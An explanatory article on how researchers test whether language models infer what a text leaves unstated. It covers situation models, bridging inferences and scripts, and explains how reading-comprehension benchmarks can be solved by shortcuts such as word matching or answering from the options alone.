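# Testing whether language models understand what a text leaves unsaid

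## What does a text leave unsaid, and what does a reader add?

Reading comprehension is the ability to work out what a text means. Most texts give a reader only part of what that takes, because writers leave out whatever they expect readers to know. Researchers have asked since at least 1960 whether a machine could supply the missing part. Today the machines in question are mostly language models, programs that learn to predict text, and people test them with questions about short passages like this one:

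> Rosa put the soup on the stove and went to answer the phone. When she came back, the kitchen was full of smoke. She opened the window and ordered a pizza.

The explicit content of a text is what its words state, which here is a few actions and one fact about the kitchen. Somebody who knew English but had never seen a kitchen could infer a little more from the words alone. Rosa must have left, since she came back. The window was shut until she opened it. The person who ordered the pizza is the one who had put the soup on, because "she" can't refer to anyone else in the story.

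A reader infers everything else from background knowledge, the facts about the world that the text does not supply. The reader infers that the stove was on, that the soup burned and the smoke came from the pot, and that the call lasted minutes rather than seconds. The reader also infers that Rosa opened the window to let the smoke out, and that the pizza replaces the soup, which was going to be a meal but is now inedible. The words "burn", "pot" and "meal" do not occur in the story, yet a person retelling it to a friend would probably say that Rosa burned her dinner. All this is implicit content, which is what a text conveys or takes for granted without stating it.

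None of these inferences is certain. If a fourth sentence said that the toaster had caught fire, a reader would readily drop the inference that the soup burned, and might also start to doubt what they had inferred about the pizza.

### Wording, propositions, situation

Psychologists of reading distinguish three levels at which a person can represent a text. The first is the exact wording. The second is the textbase, the network of propositions (simple claims such as "Rosa opened the window") that the text expresses. The third is the situation model, a representation of the events the text describes, which the reader builds from the text and background knowledge. According to Graesser and Zwaan's summary of the theory, readers mostly keep the exact wording of only the latest clause.

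The scheme owes most to the psychologist Walter Kintsch. In *Comprehension*, Kintsch and Rawson illustrate it with two sentences from a lesson on the heart. The sentences explain that blood flows down from the atria into the ventricles through openings called valves, which open one way, like trapdoors. A reader with a correct textbase can repeat the sentences by rote and report that they concern valves. But if that reader does not recall that the heart has two halves, each with an upper chamber above a lower one, they cannot draw correct inferences about how the heart works and, for Kintsch and Rawson, have not really understood the text.

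Some of the best evidence that people build this further representation comes from memory errors. *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (Zwaan and Radvansky, 1998) describes an experiment that Bransford, Barclay and Franks published in 1972. Some participants heard that three turtles rested on a floating log and a fish swam beneath them. Later they often "recognised" a sentence they had never heard, in which the fish swam beneath "it" (the log) instead of "them". Other participants heard that the turtles rested beside the log, and they rarely made the matching mistake. The same pronoun changed in both cases, so neither the wording nor the propositions can explain the difference. The scene can explain it, because a fish under turtles on a log is also under the log, but it need not be if the turtles are beside the log.

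Background knowledge can matter more than skill with words. In a study by Schneider and Körkel that Zwaan and Radvansky also discuss, third-graders who knew a lot about soccer recalled 54% of the ideas in a text about a match, while seventh-graders who knew little recalled 42%.

A situation model covers time, place, causes, people's goals, and the people and objects involved. For Rosa's story, it would include where she was while the soup burned and why she wanted the pizza. Linking each sentence to the one before is not enough to produce a situation model. Zwaan and Radvansky quote a made-up text whose sentences are linked this way but don't describe a single situation. In it, two Danish fishmongers come to blows, one of them has a cousin in prison, the same man's wife has lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked.

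Readers need inferences even to build the textbase, for instance to work out whom a pronoun refers to, so the division between textbase and situation model does not exactly match the division between what a text states and what a reader adds. Kintsch and Rawson do not claim that people store the levels separately, and the levels are better understood as kinds of information.

### Bridges, presuppositions and scripts

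A bridging inference is the link a reader supplies between two sentences. In Kintsch and Rawson's example, "Fred parked the car. He locked the door", the reader takes the door to be the car's. "The kitchen" in Rosa's story requires the same kind of inference. The story hasn't mentioned a kitchen before, but it has mentioned a stove, and stoves are found in kitchens.

In *Bridging*, the psychologist Herbert Clark collected many kinds of these links. Some are nearly automatic. After "I looked into the room", a reader accepts "the ceiling" at once, because rooms have ceilings. Readers make other links only to make sense of the second sentence. A reader told that a man walked into a room doesn't think of chandeliers until the next sentence begins "The chandeliers". Likewise, a reader told that John was murdered yesterday and that "the knife lay nearby" concludes that the murderer stabbed him.

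Clark also asked where readers stop making inferences. In "Alex went to a party last night. He's going to get drunk again tonight," the obvious bridge is that Alex gets drunk whenever he goes to a party. A reader could also suppose that he meets women at parties, that their high voices remind him of his mother, that thinking of her makes him angry, and that anger makes him drink. Clark's rule is that listeners build the shortest bridge that fits what the speaker could expect them to know. He limits the rule to inferences the speaker intends. When Richard Nixon told reporters that he was not a crook, listeners inferred that he was in trouble, which he did not intend to convey.

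Readers must add some things to make sense of a text, and could add others if they had time. Psychologists disagree about how much people infer unprompted. Kintsch and Rawson report that readers who learn that dark clouds are gathering do not necessarily conclude that it rained, but do connect the clouds to the rain once the next sentence mentions a downpour. They also separate inferences that need knowledge of the world from inferences that need only the text. For example, if Fred is taller than Mary and Mary is taller than Tim, readers can infer that Fred is taller than Tim without knowing anything else about them, though many will not do so unless asked.

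A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts, and a particular word often signals it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "China has stopped stockpiling metals", which presupposes that China used to stockpile them. The usual test is to negate the sentence. "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" reverses the main claim but still presupposes the earlier stockpiling. A reader who knows English can recognize this presupposition without knowing anything about China or metals. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed a broader notion, in which speakers, rather than sentences, presuppose whatever they treat as common ground with their audience. In that sense, anyone who tells Rosa's story presupposes that stoves get hot.

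A script is knowledge of who takes part in a routine event, what objects they use, and in what order things happen. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, the computer scientist Roger Schank sketched a restaurant script in which a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves, and each step makes the next one possible. The script explains why a storyteller can mention "the waitress" without introducing her. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) give a story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers can infer that John ate, though the story has no sentence about it.

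People share these scripts to a surprising degree. When Bower and colleagues asked 33 Stanford students to list what happens at a restaurant, only four of the 730 actions listed were mentioned by just one student. In their memory experiments, people who had read stories based on scripts tended to confuse actions the story had stated with actions they had filled in from the script.

A script can help a reader build a situation model, but Zwaan and Radvansky distinguish the two as type and token. The restaurant script fits restaurant visits in general, while a situation model represents one particular lunch with one particular companion. A reader who relied on the script alone would give the usual answer about restaurants and be wrong whenever the visit was unusual. Schank saw a related danger, that the word "restaurant" alone might call up the script where it doesn't apply, as when a text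 describes a truck delivering fuel oil to a restaurant.

### An old problem for machines

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) based his argument on the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where Little John found his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, and a translator into most languages has to choose between them. Readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel argued that no amount of surrounding text would let a machine without this knowledge make the same choice.

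Bar-Hillel's colleagues first asked why they shouldn't give the machine the knowledge. He replied that this would take a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know endless facts that they do not store but infer when needed. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. A machine would therefore need to draw the right inference at the right moment, as well as have a stock of facts.

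Researchers tried anyway, mostly on simple stories. In *Toward A Model Of Children's Story Comprehension*, Charniak (1972) considered a story in which Janet wants Jack's paints, looks at the picture he is painting, and tells him that the paints make it look funny. A child can see that she says this because she hopes Jack will give up the paints. Charniak proposed a model that would make such inferences by relating the story to knowledge of the real world.

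Charniak soon found that a list of typical steps was not enough. In a later paper, *Organization and Inference in a Frame-Like System of Common Sense Knowledge*, he imagined Jack shopping at a supermarket when a wheel of his cart sticks. Jack fetches a second cart and finishes his shopping. Charniak's story does not mention that Jack moves his groceries to the second cart. To infer that he does, and to explain why, a program needs information about what carts are for, including that they carry only what is in them. A program that only has the instruction to put each item in the cart cannot work out what a shopper does when something goes wrong.

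Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson made a similar division. Schank and Abelson (1975), in *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, used scripts for mundane situations, with a program called SAM that applied them to stories, and reserved what they called plans for novel ones. Schank's own example of the latter is a man who wants to become chief supervisor at a plant and decides to get some arsenic. No one carries around a script for that, and every adult reader understands it. (Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that only world knowledge can resolve, grew out of the same concerns.)

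A person wrote down the knowledge in systems of this sort. If such a program correctly explained why Jack moved his groceries, its author could point to the line about carts that produced the answer.

### Language models and the tests people give them

With a language model there is no such line to point to. A language model assigns probabilities to text. In the standard formulation, which Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, set out, the probability of a sequence of words $w_1, \dots, w_N$ is a product with one factor per word:

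$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of each word given all the words before it. Some models instead fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides. Training adjusts the model until it predicts a very large body of text well. To answer a question, the model either generates a reply word by word or scores several candidate replies, and the most likely one is chosen. The model's stored knowledge is whatever it learned in training and can use without finding it in the prompt.

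Language models train on text that has the same gaps as any other. Weir and colleagues point out that a woman who says "I have to walk my dog" does not first explain that people have dogs and that dogs need walks. A model has to learn such facts indirectly, from what people do write.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In a reading-comprehension benchmark, each item consists of a passage, a question about it and an answer to score. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) explains that the model may have to mark part of the passage, choose among options or write its own answer, and that most benchmarks report plain accuracy. The paper takes from Christopher Burges a demanding ideal, under which a machine comprehends a passage if, for any question about it that most native speakers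 can answer correctly, the machine can give an answer those speakers would accept. A benchmark includes only a few of the possible questions, so the choice of questions matters a great deal.

Sugawara and colleagues show this with three questions, each worth one point, about a passage in which a princess, while her mother sleeps, climbs out of a tower and wanders into a forest. A reader can answer "Who climbed out of the castle?" with the subject of one sentence. "Where did the princess wander after escaping?" ought to require a reader to connect several sentences and recognize that climbing out of the tower was an escape. To say what would have happened if the mother had been awake, the reader has to understand the situation and imagine events that the passage does not contain.

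The total of such points is meaningful only if the test has construct validity, which means that it measures the ability its makers say it measures. In psychology, a construct is an abstract concept such as vocabulary or comprehension. An arithmetic exam written in long, tangled sentences has poor construct validity if pupils fail it because they cannot follow the sentences. Sugawara and colleagues adopt an analysis by the psychologist Samuel Messick, who divided construct validity into six aspects. Applied to reading, these concern whether the questions cover the skills that make up comprehension, whether a correct answer depends on the intended process, whether the scoring reflects the structure of the ability, whether results carry over to other datasets and models, whether scores relate to other measures as expected, and what consequences, including unfair ones, follow from using the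 scores.

The first sentence of Rosa's story answers "Where did Rosa put the soup?" in nearly the same words as the question, but a reader has to infer the answer to "Why did Rosa order a pizza?" A person would say "because the soup burned." A model could give the same answer without keeping track of the stove, the phone call or what Rosa meant to eat, if its training text included enough stories in which smoke in the kitchen is followed by a takeaway.

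*Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the modest claim that a model behaves, on a given task, as if it had a situation model from the stronger claim that it builds the kind of situation model people build. Even the modest claim needs more support than one right answer about a pizza. It needs evidence that the model supplied the unstated part of the text and did not just produce the words that usually go with the stated part.

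## How can a model answer reading questions correctly without understanding the passage?

A shortcut is a way to reach the right answer without using the ability a test is meant to measure. The most familiar shortcut on reading tests is lexical matching, which means looking for words that the question and the passage share. Jia and Liang (2017) give an example in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, using a passage about American football. The passage begins with Peyton Manning, who at 39 was the oldest quarterback ever to play in a Super Bowl. According to its last sentence, John Elway held the previous record and led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, so a model can find Elway's name by looking for the sentence that contains "38" and "Super Bowl XXXIII".

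The last sentence does not call Elway a quarterback, so a human reader has to infer it from the record, which is for the oldest quarterback. A program can skip that inference by counting the words each sentence shares with the question and picking the last sentence, the only one that contains "38" and "XXXIII". The question asks for a name and that sentence contains only one person's name, so the program answers "John Elway", and it would give the same answer if "quarterback" were a nonsense word.

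A model can sometimes answer correctly by picking a phrase of the right type, without matching the rest of the question to the passage. In *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, Sen and Saffari tested a program that uses only the question's first word. It answers a "who" question with the first person the passage mentions, a "where" question with the first place, and a "when" question with the first date. For "what", it picks the first organization, event or artwork. They compared the program with BERT, a 2018 language model, which they trained on each of five datasets. They scored both using F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the reference answer. On four of the datasets, the program got roughly 40 to 50% of BERT's score.

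A model can answer some questions without the passage by using common sense. If a question asks what Rosa did to let the smoke out of the kitchen, for example, a model can guess that she opened a window. It may also remember the relevant facts from training. In other cases, a model can learn to ignore the question. If most stories in a benchmark end with somebody walking into a room, and most questions ask where that person is, it can usually answer correctly by naming the last room.

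### What shortcuts do to a score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions with four options each. Matching finds the answer to 800 of them, and the other 200 require background knowledge. A model with no background knowledge gets the 800 right, guesses on the 200, and gets about 50 of those right as well. Its score is 85%. In general, if matching solves a share $m$ of the questions and each question has $k$ options, such a model scores

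$$m + \frac{1-m}{k},$$

which here is $0.8 + 0.2/4 = 0.85$.

A model that made all the missing inferences would score 100%, only 15 points more than a model that made none. A model that can work out half of the 200 and guesses the rest would score 92.5%, which looks like a modest improvement on a leaderboard. A model that understands four passages in five and guesses on the others would also score 85%, so the total score can't distinguish it from a model that makes none of the missing inferences.

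Nobody knows $m$ for a real benchmark in advance. Researchers can get some idea of it by taking information away.

### Tests with information removed

In an ablation study, researchers rerun a test after removing part of the input. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, did this for five reading benchmarks. They made a passage-only version by giving each passage a random question but keeping the original answer. They made a question-only version by replacing the passage with gibberish. If the task required choosing among candidate answers, they scattered the candidates through the gibberish. They then trained models on each version.

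The bAbI benchmark has 20 tasks about short machine-generated stories with a vocabulary of about 150 words. Models given only the passage scored 50% or more on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on one they scored 100%, the same as with the question. On another task, a model given only the question scored 91%, against 93% with the full input. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, one of the models did slightly better without the 20 sentences. For a preposition, the sentence around the missing word is usually enough to identify it.

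Two benchmarks seemed better designed. SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a span of text from the paragraph. One model's F1 score on SQuAD fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage. On a benchmark of CNN news stories, which replaces names with codes, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 38.3% without the question and to 25.6% without the passage. The SQuAD result seems to hold for much newer models. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that four of them answered only 2 to 6% of the original SQuAD questions without the paragraph.

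But lexical matching needs both the question and the passage, so a benchmark can pass Kaushik and Lipton's test and still be solvable by a program that matches words. Showing that SQuAD requires the passage therefore does not show that it requires understanding.

Sugawara, Stenetorp and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, used finer ablations. They listed 12 skills that reading might require and devised a way to remove the features that each skill needs. For word order, for example, they shuffled the words. If a model answers a question correctly both before and after the change, the question is solvable without that skill. They trained a large version of BERT on ten datasets, including SQuAD, and averaged how much of its score it kept:

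| What the model received | Average share of original score |
|---|---|
| Passage with its sentences in random order | 95.4% |
| Passage without function words such as "the" and "of" | 89.2% |
| Passage with the words of each sentence shuffled | 78.5% |
| Only the passage sentences most similar to the question | 69.6% |
| Passage with all its words shuffled together | 61.6% |
| Question cut down to "who", "when" or the like | 53.2% |
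| Codes in place of all words, in question and passage | 47.4% |

The last row includes a SQuAD test in which every word was replaced by a code for its part of speech and a number. The model still reached an F1 of 61.2, compared with 91.5 on the original text. Asked in code to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes, it returned the three codes that stood for "Saint Bernadette Soubirous". Because it had trained on coded text, it could learn which patterns of codes tend to surround an answer, but it could not know what any of the nouns meant.

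These averages count guessing as retained performance. On RACE, a set of school exam questions with four options each, the model scored 26.1% with coded words, which is about what guessing would give but still counts as keeping 38% of its original 68.8%. The averages also don't show how much the drop varied between datasets. When the model saw only the most similar sentences, its score fell from 63.6 to 16.9 on HotpotQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several places, and from 91.5 to 68.5 on SQuAD.

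Some ablations also remove less than they appear to. Dropping causal words such as "because" lowered the model's SQuAD score by only 0.3 points. This suggests that SQuAD rarely requires reasoning about explicit causality, which is how Sugawara and colleagues define the skill being tested. The questions may still require reasoning about causes that the text leaves implicit. Rosa's story has no "because" in it, and readers still know why she opened the window. A model's failure after an ablation also doesn't show that the question requires the skill, since, as Sugawara and colleagues point out, another model might have answered correctly without it.

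### Tests with a misleading sentence added

Jia and Liang left the passage intact and added a sentence to the end. Their program builds this sentence from the question. If the question asks which ABC division handles domestic television distribution, the program swaps in related names and opposites, so "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign". It then picks a fake answer of a suitable type, here "Central Park", and combines it with the altered question to state that the NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution. Crowdworkers correct the grammar, and others discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The program tests the remaining versions, up to five, on the model and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most.

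Adding a sentence that shares many words with the question but has no bearing on it can change a model's answer. In a football passage, the added sentence said that a quarterback named Jeff Dean wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a model that had answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Adding such sentences lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models on SQuAD from 75.4 to 36.4.

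People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5. Jia and Liang attribute most of this drop to counting only the worst result for each question, since anyone who answers the same question five times may slip once. They made a fairer comparison by adding a single sentence chosen at random. People then scored 89.2, while the sixteen models averaged about 47.

The reading models treated a sentence as if it answered the question when it only shared words with the question. Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness, and are known for changing their answers when someone alters pixels in ways no person would notice.

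The added sentence contains a wrong answer that word matching would find, so a model that returns that answer was probably matching words. This is evidence about the models as well as about SQuAD.

### What a working shortcut does and doesn't prove

If lexical matching can solve a question, answering it does not require understanding the passage. A model that answers correctly may still have understood the passage, because matching and understanding lead to the same answer. An ablation mostly measures whether shortcuts can solve a test, and a test that they can solve cannot show whether a model understands.

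One example in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) asks where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. The passage mentions Germany and the United States, and a model could correctly pick Germany just because it is the place nearest to the word "born". The paper tested programs that choose the sentence closest to the question and then extract a name, place or date of the right type. On questions that require working out who a pronoun or description refers to, the best of these programs reached an F1 of 21.5. Even the smallest BERT model in the study reached 50.9, so it must have used something better than this shortcut, or several shortcuts together. The paper concludes that performance alone cannot show whether a model uses a strategy on the questions where that strategy would be enough.

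To learn how a model gets its answers, researchers have to change the question or the passage and see whether the answer changes as it should. The same study took questions about which of two films came out earlier and replaced "earlier" with "later". The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 99.4 on the original questions and 98.9 on the reversed ones, which suggests that it was really comparing the dates. But it scored 77.2 when the questions used comparison words that had not appeared in its training questions. For the questions about pronouns and descriptions, the researchers added a sentence to the passage that changed the correct answer. RoBERTa-large's score fell from 92.0 to 70.7, and the smallest model's fell from 67.2 to 29.4. So the evidence that a model reads properly can be good for one skill and poor for another, and even good results may depend on familiar wording.

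A model can also pass such a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. In *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024) used match reports in which a player "almost" scored a goal. Of the questions that a model trained on similar examples answered correctly without "almost", it answered 94% correctly when the word cancelled the goal. But when the researchers moved the word so that the player scored from "almost 25 metres away", and the goal counted, the model got only 0.03% of these questions right. It had learned to ignore any sentence that contained "almost". Schlegel and colleagues say such tests have only "negative predictive power", since they can show that a model lacks an ability but not that it has one.

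### Newer models

Almost everything so far concerns older models, namely BERT, related models and their predecessors. Researchers trained them on thousands of questions from the same benchmark they then used as the test. The models could therefore learn the question writers' habits. People now mostly use language models without this training, so the cues may no longer matter.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the word-removal experiments on eight newer models. They used pairs of sentences instead of passages. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. To avoid counting guesses as retained performance, they measured

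$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original text, $s_{\text{pert}}$ the score on the damaged text, and $c$ the score from guessing. A model that falls to chance gets an $R$ of 0.

When all nouns were removed, every system that answered directly kept between 36 and 72% of its above-chance score on MNLI, an older benchmark. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models, the range was 14 to 29%. An older BERT-style model also kept much more of its score on MNLI than on ANLI. The one exception was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers. It kept similar shares on both, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

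Models may have seen MNLI in training, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also had 368 new items made from recent Wikipedia text. Some followed the style of MNLI, in which a "not" in the second sentence often signals a contradiction, and others avoided such cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the others. The reverse happened when they removed the small words that carry the cues. Since no model could have memorised the new items, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that the models' robustness to missing nouns comes from shortcuts in the benchmark.

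The nearest equivalent for documents is *EpiQAL* (2026), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about epidemiology articles. It compares how models score when given the right article, a wrong one, none, or only the answer options. With only the options, models did no better than chance. They scored lower with a wrong article than with none, so they were evidently using what they read. But in one comparison, the right article raised two models' scores by about 20 and 24 points, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini gained little. A good score from either of those two would therefore be poor evidence that it had read the article.

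*SCOP* (2025) discarded more than 90% of 37,023 reading questions because GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B answered them correctly without the document. For many of the questions, however, it put the correct answer into a yes-no question and discarded the item if either model answered yes. Random guessing by the two models would have removed three quarters of those, so 90% is an upper estimate of the share that can be answered without the document.

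Distracting text also still lowers models' accuracy. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models become less accurate and reason for longer as irrelevant material becomes more similar to the question. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) mixed misleading passages into long inputs and found that much of the loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of those passages. These results resemble Jia and Liang's but are weaker evidence of lexical matching, because a passage that closely resembles the question is also harder to rule out for a reader who understands it.

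### Answering from the options alone

On a multiple-choice test, a model can also use the options to work out the answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models the options without the questions, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions that mostly have four options.

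Some correct answers came from crude tricks. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because the engine was the only option not found in a kitchen. This was the right answer to the question, which asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which would also be right, the model chose the bottle.

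More often, the models' written reasoning showed them recalling facts, eliminating false options or trying to guess the question. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it answered incorrectly. Written reasoning is not a fully reliable record of how a model reached its answer, but Balepur and colleagues make a fair case that answering correctly without the question is not always a flaw. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to auditing benchmarks by flagging a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they reconstruct differs from the real one.

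That rule is too lenient for a reading test. A model can cleverly work out the question "Why did Rosa order a pizza?" from four possible reasons, then pick the most sensible one, without reading the story.

Models also tend to favour certain positions, and a habit of answering "A" can raise a model's score if "A" is often correct. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, separates this habit from the use of the options' content, using a Ukrainian exam for judges. He hid the question and moved the correct option into each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options contain, its accuracy for each position equals how often it picks that position, so the four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%. GPT-5.6 averaged about 50%. Llama 3.1 8B beat chance with the options in their original order, scoring 29.2%, but it did so by answering "A" 92% of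 the time.

Ovcharov also tried to fix the problem by removing the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, which left 8,128 of 11,990. Without seeing the remaining questions, Haiku then scored 20.4%, which is below chance, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Ovcharov found no sign that recall of the published exam explained this. The stronger model could apparently tell which option sounded like real law. That ability is arguably part of what a law exam is meant to test, but on a test where the passage should decide the answer, it is a shortcut that works better the more a model knows. A second legal benchmark, LEXam, did not have the problem, because its options are combinations such as "i and iii", which mean nothing without the question.

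Models that can answer from the options alone may not do so when they also have the question. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) tested this more directly by keeping the questions and making some options longer. Models up to GPT-4o scored higher when the correct option was the longer one and lower when a wrong option was. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options, and found that large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to write an answer without them.

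One remedy is to remove the answer options, let the model write its own answer, and compare that with a reference answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that, on a set of mathematics problems, agreement with the true results was only 0.26 for multiple-choice scoring but 0.97 when a small model compared free answers with the reference. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) keeps the options but pools them across several questions about the same context, so the model must choose from a list that also includes plausible answers to the other questions. Some pools omit the correct answer to a question, and the model should then reply "none".

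Neither remedy stops a model from matching words in the question to words in the passage. Even without answer options, a model asked about the quarterback who was 38 can copy "John Elway" from the sentence that shares the most words with the question.

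## How have reading tests separated stated answers from unstated ones?

Researchers can label each question by where its answer comes from, as teachers were doing in the 1970s, and then score each group separately. If a model finds answers only by matching words, it should do well on questions whose answers are in the text and badly on the rest.

### Questions for schoolchildren

In 1978 the reading researchers Pearson and Johnson divided answers into those stated in a sentence of the text, those a reader gets by combining parts of the text, and those that require the reader's own knowledge. *The Effect of Background Knowledge on Young Children's Comprehension* (Pearson, Hansen and Gordon, 1979) illustrates the first and third types with a sentence about a king who prohibited public meetings because he was afraid of an uprising. "Why did the King prohibit public meetings?" has a stated answer,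 even though it is a "why" question. To say why he was afraid of an uprising, a child has to know something about kings.

Teachers use friendlier names for the three kinds, which Corwin's *Question-Answer Relationship Comparison Chart* lists as "Right There", "Think and Search" and "Author and You". In the last, the reader combines clues in the text with what they already know. Teachers also use a fourth category, "On My Own", which *Pedagogical Agents for Fostering Question-Asking Skills in Children* (2020) describes as questions whose answers are not in the text. A child can often answer these without reading the text.

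Rosa's story allows all of these, as well as a question with no answer:

| Question | Answer | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Rosa put the soup? | On the stove | One sentence |
| What was Rosa doing while the kitchen filled with smoke? | Answering the phone | Two sentences combined |
| What was burning? | The soup | The story and background knowledge |
| What do people use stoves for? | Cooking | Background knowledge alone |
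| Who was on the phone? | The story doesn't say | Nowhere |

The label depends on the passage as well as the question. If the story included the sentence "The soup had burned", the third question would move up to the first row. Pearson and colleagues used this in an experiment with 20 second-graders. They wrote two versions of a passage about spiders and asked the same ten questions about both, but each version stated the answers to a different five. On average, children got about one more question right out of five when the passage stated the answers. The questions were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the difference.

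In an earlier experiment, the same researchers compared ten children who knew a lot about spiders with ten who knew little but read about equally well. The knowledgeable children did significantly better on questions with unstated answers, but not on questions with stated ones, as one would expect if the labels are right. But with so few children, the difference between the two effects was not itself significant.

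Makers of school tests try to prevent this kind of advantage. They choose or write passages that need common knowledge but not specialized knowledge, according to Core Knowledge, an American group that campaigns for teaching more factual knowledge. A child should not lose marks for knowing nothing about yachts. The group points out that these tests therefore measure broad common knowledge as part of reading skill. A child who could not say what was burning in Rosa's kitchen would get a lower reading score.

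Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019), in *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive*, make a similar distinction for machines. If a passage mentions a country, they think a reading test should not ask for the country's population, which is a separate fact. But if a passage says that Bill loves Mary and that she has just learned she has cancer, they think understanding it includes understanding that Bill will be sad. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy.

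### Benchmarks for machines

It is hard to get people to write questions about a text that the text doesn't answer. In a trial for *MCScript* (Ostermann, Modi and colleagues, 2018), question writers who saw the stories wrote questions that stayed too close to the wording. For the benchmark itself, the question writers saw only an everyday situation, such as planting a tree, and other people wrote stories about the same situations. Five workers then judged, for each pairing of a story and a question, whether the story gave the answer, whether they could infer it from knowledge of the routine, or neither. In one story, the narrator buys an oak and plants it in the garden, and the model has to say whether the narrator dug the hole with a shovel or with bare hands.

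The best model in the study scored 75.2% on the questions that needed knowledge and 70.9% on those the story answered. A test of missing knowledge should produce the opposite pattern. Ostermann and colleagues suggested that the model had memorized the usual answers. A year later, *MCScript2.0* (Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal, 2019) traced the problem to the question writers, who had seen no story and so asked about the situation in general. "Where did they wash their hair?" nearly always had the answer "in the shower", whatever the story. The label implied an "Author and You" question, but this one is closer to "On My Own" because readers can usually answer it without the story.

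For MCScript2.0, writers saw the story and asked about one highlighted sentence, which the researchers then deleted. One story skips from pouring batter into a pan to the finished cake. The question is when the bakers put the pan in the oven, and the options are after mixing the batter and after eating the cake. The researchers also used a program to pick wrong answers that were hard for a simple word-based classifier to reject. This time the gap went in the expected direction, with the best model scoring 78% on questions the story answered and 67% on those that needed outside knowledge. Its overall score was 72%, down from 80% on the original MCScript. About two thirds of that drop came from the new wrong answers rather than the new questions.

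Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmos QA*, took passages from personal blogs and asked workers to write questions about causes, effects, likely facts and what might have happened otherwise. In one passage, the writer needs somebody to dress them every morning and tie their shoes, and the best explanation among the options is a physical disability. Nearly all the questions need common sense, so Cosmos QA has too few questions with stated answers to allow a useful comparison. In the paper's tests, a version of BERT scored 67.1% with the passage and 55.9% without it, while guessing would give 25%. Much of the benchmark therefore tests general knowledge of what is plausible.

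*Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering* (Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues, 2020) presents QuAIL, a benchmark that mixes questions with stated answers, unstated answers and no answer about the same texts. It uses 800 excerpts of 300 to 350 words from fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. Workers wrote roughly equal numbers of nine types of question about them. Three types rely on the text, five rely on world knowledge, and one has no answer. In one excerpt, a beast bites a hunter named Ranur on the hand, and his companion immediately shoots Ranur dead. The text gives the colour of the beast's fur, but a reader has to infer that the bite is extremely dangerous. A reader can't tell what the others did with Ranur's body, so the correct choice for that question is "not enough information", an option that every question has.

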